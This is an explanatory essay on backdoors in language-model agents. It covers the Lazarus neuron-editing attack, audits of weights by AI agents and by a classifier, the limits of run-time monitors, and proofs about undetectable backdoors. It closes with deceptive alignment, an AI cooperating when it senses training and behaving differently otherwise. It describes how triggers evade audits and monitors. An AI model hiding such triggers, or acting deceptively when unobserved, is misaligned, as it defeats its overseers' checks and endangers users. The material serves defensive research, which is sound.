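The Gaperon models learned their triggers from data, and the triggers act through many components, starting in the early layers. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) instead planted backdoors in already trained language models by changing fewer than ten neurons in one layer. They call the attack Lazarus because it revives dormant neurons, which normally have almost no effect on the output. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the attack's core idea on its own in February 2026.

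The attack targets agents, which are language models whose output can include commands that other software runs. When the trigger appears, the edited model outputs a command the attacker chose. The experiments mostly used a harmless command that prints a marker. An attacker needs write access to the checkpoint, the file that stores the model's weights. An insider or the publisher of a modified copy would have this access. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026).

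### Dormant neurons

The neurons in these models have a gate, which controls how much of their signal passes. For an input $h$, a neuron's activation is

$$a(h)=\text{silu}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h),\qquad \text{silu}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $g$ and $u$ are two lists of weights. The neuron then adds $a(h)$ times a fixed output vector $d$ to the residual stream. The function silu is a smooth relative of ReLU. A gate score $g\cdot h$ of 10 gives almost exactly 10, while a score of −10 gives about −0.0005, which practically silences the neuron.

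Unmodified models also contain many neurons that contribute almost nothing on normal inputs, so silence alone is not evidence of a backdoor. Lazarus makes dormant neurons spike when the trigger is present. Each promotes one token of the command, so a short command needs only a few.

Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last MLP layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B. When the model generated text freely, it produced the command in about 99% of sessions with the trigger. Without the trigger, it produced the command in no sessions in one setup and in 0.14% of sessions (about three of 2,169) in the other. Two larger models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT, were less consistent. The Hacker News reports that their success rates on recorded sessions ranged from 51% to 99.5%.

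### Ordinary tests and run-time monitors

The attacker does not poison any training data, so filters that compare training samples cannot detect the attack. Benchmark scores also do little to expose it. The original Qwen model answered 61.7% of questions correctly on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, and two edited versions scored 57.5% and 60.4%. On the 2026 edition, all three scored between 65.4% and 65.8%. On Terminal-Bench, a test of agent tasks, the original completed 41 of 88 tasks and each edited version completed 37. Each task was attempted only once, so a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

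A more sensitive test is the KL divergence, which measures how much the next-token probabilities have changed. On normal prompts, it averaged 0.001 to 0.002 for the edited Nemotron models that Zeng and colleagues fitted with all their data. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, measured 0.057 between two copies of GPT-2 that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ, but the edit seems to disturb normal behaviour less than routine retraining does. Measuring the divergence also requires the original model, and a defender who has that can compare the weights directly.

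A tester could find the backdoor by including the trigger in a test, but would have to guess what the trigger is. Zeng and colleagues give the example of an agent that misbehaves when it sees the date 2027-01-01, which probably would not appear in a test run in 2026.

A run-time monitor doesn't have to guess the trigger, but it has to read the edited layer. The edit is in the last MLP, so every earlier layer produces exactly the same activations as in the original model when given the same text. Detectors that learn normal activations from a middle layer could therefore react only to the trigger text, which may be an ordinary date or server name. In the last MLP, the edited neurons go from near zero to a large value as the model computes the command. This abrupt change between layers resembles the provenance violations that NIC checks for.

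A monitor of that layer might catch the first token of the command before the agent has a complete command to run. It could not warn the operator earlier, because the neurons look dormant until the trigger arrives. It might also raise many false alarms, because neurons that respond to rare but harmless inputs would also leave their usual range. If each of 12,000 neurons left its range independently on one token in a million, the monitor would raise an alarm about every 83 tokens. Zeng and colleagues tested audits of the weights, not monitors of this kind.

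A defender who has the original model can narrow down what to monitor. *Watch the Weights* (2025) monitors the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that this method flagged 56% to 100% of backdoor prompts with a false positive rate of at most 1%.

Removing dormant neurons might also disable the backdoor even if no one has detected it. An older defence called fine-pruning deletes neurons that stay silent on normal data and then trains the model a little more. Zeng and colleagues consider the edited neurons candidates for pruning, but they did not establish whether pruning them removes the command.

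### What the auditors looked for

An audit of the weights can find the edit before the trigger ever appears. There is a mathematical reason to expect a trace. The size of $\text{silu}(z)$ is never more than the size of $z$, so the size of a neuron's contribution to the residual stream is limited by

$$\|a(h)\,d\|\ \le\ \|g\|\,\|u\|\,\|d\|\,\|h\|^2$$

The edited neurons must outweigh the rest of the network to force a token that the model would not otherwise choose. For an input of a given length, a neuron can contribute strongly only if the product of its three weight lengths is large. Zeng and colleagues use a similar bound to prove that, under certain conditions, a threshold on this product flags every edited neuron. The guarantee does not cover the detector they tested, which uses different measures. An unedited neuron can also have a large product.

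The researchers tried two kinds of audit on 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. In the direct audits, an AI agent, either GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, received one full checkpoint and had up to two hours to judge it "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined". The agent could inspect the weights and run the model, but it did not have the original weights, the attack code, the trigger, the command or any hint about where to look.

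The second audit is a small classifier based on five measurements of the last MLP layer. Analysis by an AI agent inspired two of them:

- whether any neuron's three weight lengths have an unusually large or small product for the layer
- whether any neuron ranks near the top or bottom of the layer on all three lengths

The other three come from the mathematics of the attack, and apply to the neuron with the longest output vector:

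- how closely its two lists of input weights align
- how closely its output vector points towards a single token
- how unusual the length of its output vector is

A logistic regression combines the five numbers into a probability that someone has edited the checkpoint. Like the direct audits, it needs no reference model. Zeng and colleagues trained it on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66.

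Using all five measurements, the classifier flagged 91.4% of the edited test checkpoints and 9.7% of the clean ones, and its AUROC was 0.98. Using only the two agent-inspired measurements, it also flagged 91.4% of the edited checkpoints, but 32.3% of the clean ones. Using only the other three, it flagged 80% of the edited checkpoints and 9.7% of the clean ones. The table compares the full classifier with the direct audits, counting only a verdict of "tampered" as an alarm. The last column assumes that one checkpoint in 1,000 is edited.

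| Auditor | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged | Share of alarms that are real, at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-measurement classifier | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 (72.8%) | 1 of 103 (1.0%) | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 (56.1%) | 2 of 103 (1.9%) | 2.8% |

Astra never labeled an edited checkpoint as clean, but it reached no decision on 102 of the 103 clean ones. Opus 5.5 correctly labeled 96 clean checkpoints as clean, but it wrongly gave 47 edited ones the same label.

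### How far the result generalizes

The test set is small, so three false alarms in 31 are compatible with an underlying false positive rate anywhere from about 2% to 26%. The edited checkpoints are also very similar to one another. They come from three base models with two triggers each, and most differ only in the settings used to refine the edit. Because Zeng and colleagues split the checkpoints at random, the classifier was trained on checkpoints very similar to those in its test set. There were 38 edited versions of each base model and apparently only one unedited copy, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognize the models. It would be better to test the classifier on a base model left out of training entirely.

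The agent-inspired measurements may also have relied partly on knowledge of the attack. Zeng and colleagues describe the session that produced the suggestions as "code-informed", which presumably means the agent had seen the attack's code. In a separate early trial, Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in a Nemotron checkpoint and recovered the marker in the command, but one of those neurons happened to appear in an example in its instructions. In another session, an agent auditing the unedited model mistook a harmless but extreme activation for tampering.

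Weight audits have also done well on other backdoors. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that classified every test item correctly. It examines LoRA adapters, small files of weight changes that users add to a base model, so the auditor sees the changes separately from the original weights. However, Khilar cites work in which the AUROC of such detection fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. The models in the Lazarus study have 8 to 31 billion parameters, so size does not always prevent detection.

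Zeng and colleagues tested their classifier only on the kind of edit it was built for. Khilar studied a different weight audit and found that an attacker who knows what it measures can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

### If one checkpoint in a thousand is edited

Edited checkpoints made up just over half of the test set but are probably rare in practice. In 1,000 checkpoints of which one is edited, the classifier would flag about 97 of the 999 clean ones and have a 91.4% chance of finding the edited one. The ratio of real to false alarms is

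$$\frac{0.001\times0.914}{0.999\times0.097}\approx\frac{1}{106}$$

That is about 106 false alarms for each edited checkpoint found. An alarm raises the chance that a checkpoint is edited from 0.1% to about 0.9%, and a checkpoint that passes has only about a 0.01% chance of being edited. The classifier is therefore useful for choosing which checkpoints to examine further, but an alarm alone isn't enough reason to reject one.

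A second check would have to remove nearly all of the false alarms. If it confirms a share $T$ of the edited checkpoints that reach it and a share $F$ of the clean ones, at least half of the remaining alarms are real only if

$$\frac{T}{F}\ge106$$

For at least half of its alarms to be real, a check that confirmed 90% of the edited checkpoints would have to wrongly confirm no more than 0.85% of the clean ones, or about one in 118. For nine out of ten alarms to be real, the limit would be about one in 1,060.

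Astra's direct audit has a ratio of 75, fairly close to the first target. If its errors were independent of the classifier's, about 41% of the alarms that both raised would be real, and together they would catch about two-thirds of the edited checkpoints. But both examine the weights, so a clean model with an odd neuron could mislead both. Astra's single false alarm in 103 is also too little evidence for a precise ratio. To show with 95% confidence that a check's false positive rate is below 0.85%, a tester would need about 350 clean checkpoints without one false alarm. The classifier should already have flagged these checkpoints, and finding that many would mean scanning about 3,600.

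Using the two audits in sequence would at least save work. At two hours each, auditing 100,000 checkpoints directly would take up to 200,000 hours of agent time, compared with about 19,500 hours for only those the classifier flagged.

Tanveer had a similar problem with a scanner that can work without a reference model. It labeled four of five backdoored checkpoints "backdoored", but it labeled the fifth and all 17 clean ones "suspicious". In this small test, an operator who investigated only the checkpoints labeled "backdoored" would have had no false alarms but would have missed one backdoor. Investigating the "suspicious" ones too would have meant checking all 22.

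Comparing the weights with the originals should be a much better second check. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of Zeng's co-authors, as saying that reliable detection requires it. If a file is supposed to be an exact copy, any difference shows that it isn't one. A legitimately fine-tuned model is harder to judge because many of its weights have changed, though those changes tend to be spread broadly, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons. The comparison also depends on the original being clean, and an insider could have edited the weights before release.

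A check could also try to recover the trigger. Khilar's audit compares the suspect model with its base and a few clean fine-tuned versions, then identifies the token most likely to belong to a trigger. In two small models, it identified a correct token for each of the 14 ordinary backdoors, all planted by fine-tuning. An auditor can then test likely phrases on the model in an isolated environment. If one produces the attacker's command, a false alarm is very unlikely, but failing to find a trigger doesn't prove the checkpoint is clean.

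## What mathematical results say about detection

Zeng and colleagues proved that a threshold on weight lengths detects one kind of edit under certain conditions. Other mathematical results apply to every possible detector, including those that read activations. Each depends on assumptions about the attacker, the model or the available computing power.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

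*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) treats a classifier and its detector as a single system that takes an input and returns either a class or a rejection. Its proof applies whether the detector reads pixels, activation codes or anything else.

The system is robust on a natural input $x$, up to a distance $\varepsilon$, if it classifies $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Tramèr showed how to turn any such system into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to $\varepsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered input $\hat x$, the new classifier follows these steps:

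1. Run the original system on $\hat x$. If it returns a class, give that answer.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search the inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and give that input's class.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The search in step 2 must succeed, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the system accepts it. Any accepted input $x'$ that the search finds satisfies

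$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

The original system is robust up to $\varepsilon$, so it must have classified $x'$ correctly. An answer from step 1 is correct for the same reason. So the new classifier can fail only on natural inputs where the original system was also not robust.

An example with one-number inputs shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose natural inputs of class A are at 0, those of class B are at 10, and the system accepts only inputs within 1 of either point. Moving an A by up to 8 never produces the answer B, so $\varepsilon=8$. If an attacker moves an A to 4, the new classifier searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted inputs only between 0 and 1, and answers A. An input at 5 could be a shifted A or a shifted B, so no classifier can be right in both cases, but a detector can reject it. Similarly, an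 error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust up to $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects an input if the classifier assigns a different class to any input within $\varepsilon/2$ of it.

Both constructions may be impractically slow, because searching the neighbourhood of an input is computationally hard for a deep network. A fast robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast robust classifier does. Tramèr doubts this helps much. A lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, and neither construction needs extra data.

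Tramèr also used the theorem to check published claims about 14 detectors, calculating the share of images on which each was supposedly robust, usually from its error rates. For 12 of them, this share was higher than the best robust classifier of the time could achieve at half the distance. The table gives some of the comparisons, with changes per pixel on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Detector | Images | Largest change | Robust accuracy implied by published results | Best robust classifier at half that change |
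|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | 4 per pixel | at least 96% | 85% |
| NIC | ImageNet | 2 per pixel | at least 68% | 55% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | straight-line distance of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Detector that adds random noise | CIFAR-10 | 8 per pixel | at least 66% | 79% |

Either these detectors were an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification, or the attacks used to test them were too weak. The second is much more likely, because most of the evaluations did not use adaptive attacks. Passing the check is not evidence of robustness, however. The detector that adds random noise passed, although Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

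Results from methods with mathematically guaranteed accuracy closely match the theorem. One certified classifier was provably correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 images for changes of up to 4 per pixel, and a certified detector reached 37% for changes of up to 8.

Reading activations is therefore not an easy way around the problem of robust classification. The theorem does not rule out a detector that catches ordinary attacks, or one that tolerates about twice as much change as a classifier can. Its proof relies on the triangle inequality, so it applies only to measures of distance that obey it. Patches are usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels they cover, which does not obey the inequality, so the theorem does not cover adversarial patches or many backdoor triggers.

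In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved that every classification task that is easy enough to learn has at least one of two things. One is an attack that fools every defender with less than roughly the square root of the attacker's resources, using inputs that the defender flags about as often as natural ones. The other is a defence that answers correctly or flags the attack whenever the attacker has a similar disadvantage in resources. The proof does not establish which of these exists for a practical task such as recognizing photographs. Tasks with many valid answers, such as generating text, can have neither. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues constructed a task that has neither, in which a defender gains by doing extra computation after the input arrives.

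### Backdoors that no efficient audit can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, considered a customer who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. They call the backdoor undetectable if no algorithm that runs in polynomial time can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. (Polynomial time is the usual mathematical standard for a feasible computation.)

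Their result for a customer who can only query the model applies to any classifier. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. These are enough to build digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature checker to the network. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the normal answer if the signature is valid. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Seeing earlier triggered inputs does not help anyone forge a new one.

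That guarantee does not rule out activation-based detection, because the signature checker is not hidden from someone who can inspect the network's internals. If one neuron's activation indicates whether the signature is valid, it will be inactive on normal inputs and active on triggered ones, so a run-time monitor that covers it could catch the attack.

Hiding a backdoor from someone who sees the weights is harder. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this only for networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed while training adjusts the output layer. One version uses cosine neurons:

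$$h(x)=\text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest trainer draws the hidden weights $g_i$ from a normal distribution. The dishonest company draws them from a distribution that looks the same but makes every product $g_i\cdot k$ with a secret vector $k$ close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $k$ to an input therefore shifts each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign, so the sum and the answer also change sign.

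To find the pattern, an auditor would have to solve continuous learning with errors. This problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points), and much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on those lattice problems. A second version uses ReLU neurons and relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, which here means finding a direction that has unusual variance and involves only a few of the input values. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that spectral signatures and SPECTRE cannot detect these backdoors without solving the same problems.

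Anyone who has the weights can compute the activations for any input they can produce. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the result therefore rules out every efficient activation-based audit of these networks. It does not cover a run-time monitor, which receives the triggered input itself. In the cosine network, the trigger reverses every hidden activation, so a triggered input would have activations almost opposite to those of the clean inputs it resembles. A monitor with enough similar clean inputs might detect this. Someone who obtained both an input and its triggered version could subtract one from the other to find $k$.

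Several later papers cover more realistic networks, though with practical drawbacks or weaker guarantees. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. This is still far too slow for practical use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the sparse-component approach to pretrained image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports backdoors in modern classifiers that withstood several defences, based on tests rather than a proof.

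In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved a stronger guarantee that holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. It requires a fixed, random first layer that compresses $n$ input values into $m$. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, and the later layers must neither shrink nor stretch differences too much, which excludes ordinary ReLU but allows variants that scale negative numbers down instead of setting them to zero. Someone who sees all the weights can then distinguish backdoored from honest models with an advantage over guessing of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 100-fold compression, this bound is about 0.1.

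Their backdoor makes very different inputs look alike, whereas an ordinary adversarial example makes similar inputs look different. The key is a vector $z$ that the first layer maps almost to zero. If the first layer multiplies its input by a matrix $A$, then

$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax$$

Every later layer therefore responds to $x+z$ almost exactly as it does to $x$. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is infeasible without the key to find any pair of inputs that the model confuses to a similar degree. Unlike the cosine backdoor, this one would also defeat run-time monitors that read only activations. The activations for $x+z$ would look normal whenever those for $x$ did, so a defender would have to examine the input itself.

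Defenders may still be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest averaging the model's answers over many noisy copies of the input. This removes the effect of any trigger much smaller than the noise, but an attacker can make the trigger large enough that the noise needed to remove its effect also makes the model useless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) gives methods with guarantees for cases where the correct answers follow certain simple patterns, such as a nearly linear function.

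### Poisoned data without assumptions

An attacker who only poisons data has less control than a dishonest trainer, but Khaddaj and colleagues show with examples of hats and tennis balls that a trigger can be an ordinary feature of the data, a problem that does not depend on cryptography. Statisticians can prove that a method finds planted outliers if they know something about the clean data, for instance that it roughly follows a bell curve. Nobody has such a description of natural images, so filters have to rely on other assumptions, such as latent separability.

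Khaddaj and colleagues supported their conclusion with examples instead of a general proof. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved a related theorem in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. The theorem rules out a universal detector that assumes nothing about the attacker, except when the data can take only very few values. Detectors for specific kinds of attack remain possible.

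Khaddaj and colleagues proposed a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g(k)$ be how well a model does, on average, on examples that have a certain feature when its training set contains $k$ other examples with that feature. The feature's strength is the benefit of adding one more:

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

With $p$ poisoned samples, the trigger's strength at some chosen fraction of $p$ must exceed that of every other feature that occurs in $p$ samples. This is plausible because a successful attack raises $g$ from a low value with no poison to a high one with $p$ poisoned samples, so the strength must be large somewhere in between. If a natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as a better trigger.

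The method also assumes that each training sample's effect on the model's output is roughly additive. If both assumptions hold with small enough errors, the poisoned samples are provably the group of $p$ samples that most improve the model's performance on one another, relative to the effect of the other samples. Finding this group exactly takes too long, so Khaddaj and colleagues used an approximate search. For each attack, they estimated the samples' effects by training 100,000 networks, each on a random subset of CIFAR-10. After they removed the most suspicious samples and retrained, accuracy on triggered images was 83% to 85% for all eight attacks, about the same as on clean images.

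The assumption initially failed for one attack that poisoned 5% of the data. A random half of the training set already contained about 1,250 poisoned images, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was almost zero. Training on random 30% subsets solved the problem, but the failure was found using the true poison labels, which a real defender would not have.

This method does not use activations, so an attacker could not evade it just by giving the poisoned samples normal activations. It does not make activation filters more reliable, because a trigger can be the strongest feature without forming a separate group in activation space.

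An attacker cannot use poisoned labels to install a trigger rule that is infeasible to learn, such as a signature checker. Kaneko (2026) observed in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a training procedure that installs a rule from labelled examples is itself a way of learning that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and normal inputs as the attacker used could therefore run the same procedure and recover the rule.

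Kaneko tested this on four language models using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One rule fired if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered training examples, the backdoored models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other rule multiplied each of the 16 numbers by a secret weight, added the results, and fired if the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024 was at least 512. For this rule, both the backdoored models and the defender's models stayed close to 50% accuracy on new sequences, which is the level of guessing.

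The theorem is about recovering a rule from labelled examples, which is easier than discovering the backdoor. It also assumes that the triggered inputs in training resemble those the attacker uses later. Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch break this assumption because they use weaker triggers in training than in the attack.

### Recognizing a random trigger at run time

A run-time monitor has an advantage over an auditor because it receives the suspicious input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied how much this helps by analysing a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

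1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a known class of functions.
2. Chance selects a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

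The defender has a full description of the function and can draw more inputs from the distribution. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing $f$, some simple classes would be impossible to defend. One example is the class of functions that return 1 for exactly one input and 0 for all others. The attacker could choose $f$ to return 1 only at $x^*$, and $f^*$ to return 1 only at a random input. Whether the function was $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would almost always receive a random-looking input for which it returns 0. Selecting the trigger at random after the attacker has chosen $f$ prevents this. Real attackers choose their own triggers, such as a yellow square or a date, so a guarantee for random triggers may not protect against them.

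When computing power is unlimited, the defender's chances depend on the class's VC dimension $d$, a measure of its flexibility. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is either one half or 1 minus a quantity proportional to $d\varepsilon$, whichever is larger.

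The defender wins by relearning the function and comparing outputs on the suspicious input. The defender draws slightly fewer than $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, labels them with the suspect function and uses them to predict the output for the suspicious input. Such a small sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so the prediction usually reflects the original function. The defender repeats this with new samples and raises an alarm if most predictions differ from the suspect function's output.

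For example, if $d$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, each prediction uses about 200,000 inputs and the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. Large neural networks have a far higher VC dimension. If $d$ were a billion, the same guarantee would require $f$ and $f^*$ to differ on at most one input in a trillion.

In general, this strategy takes exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn the class, the defender can use that algorithm instead to defend the class efficiently.

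Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In their proof, $f$ is an obfuscated program whose answers look random to anyone without its key. The backdoored program $f^*$ uses a version of the key with the information about the trigger $x^*$ removed, and stores the wrong answer for $x^*$ separately. A third program uses the same reduced key but stores the right answer. It behaves exactly like $f$, so the obfuscation makes those two indistinguishable. It differs from $f^*$ only in the stored answer, and nobody can tell which answer is right without the missing part of the key.

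The defender in this game can compute every internal value of the circuit, so reading activations does not help. Since neural networks can carry out any such circuit, no efficient activation monitor can protect every network. The limit in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) is narrower and concerns filters that examine a language model's prompts or answers without access to its internals. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network like the one in the proof, so monitors may still work on the networks people use.

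For some simple functions, a defender can detect a trigger even faster by looking at how the function computes its answer than by learning a copy. A decision tree checks one bit of the input after another until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, about one in a million reaches a given leaf after 20 checks. An original tree and its backdoored version differ on very few inputs, so the trigger must reach a deep leaf in at least one of them. A random trigger rarely reaches a deep leaf in the original, so it usually reaches one in the backdoored version. The defender can therefore raise an alarm whenever an input reaches a deep leaf.

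This is similar to flagging an unusual activation pattern, but the same idea can fail for other functions. Thomas Read found a counterexample, which for four input bits starts from $f=x_4x_3$, a function that returns 1 if both bits are 1. The backdoored version is

$$f^*=\big((x_1\lor x_4x_2)\,x_2\lor x_4x_3\big)\,x_3$$

where $\lor$ means "or". The two functions differ only on the input 1110. In the general version with $n$ bits, $f^*$ is equivalent to $x_1x_2\cdots x_{n-1}\lor x_nx_{n-1}$. If someone builds it in that form, the first term is 1 for only one in $2^{n-1}$ random inputs, so a monitor can easily spot the trigger. In Read's form, every gate receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight, however large $n$ is. A monitor that checks one gate at a time would notice nothing unusual. Recording all the gates together would not solve the problem, because their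 inputs include every bit of the original input and so every complete pattern is unique. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might first rewrite the formula in a form that exposes the rare term.

They study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to behave differently otherwise. In deceptive alignment, no attacker has to make the backdoor work for a random trigger, so the positive results may not carry over. But developers, unlike the defender in the game, have access to the training data and the whole training process, which could make a large difference. In the obfuscated example, anyone with the original key could compute the right answer for $x^*$ and recognize the trigger immediately.
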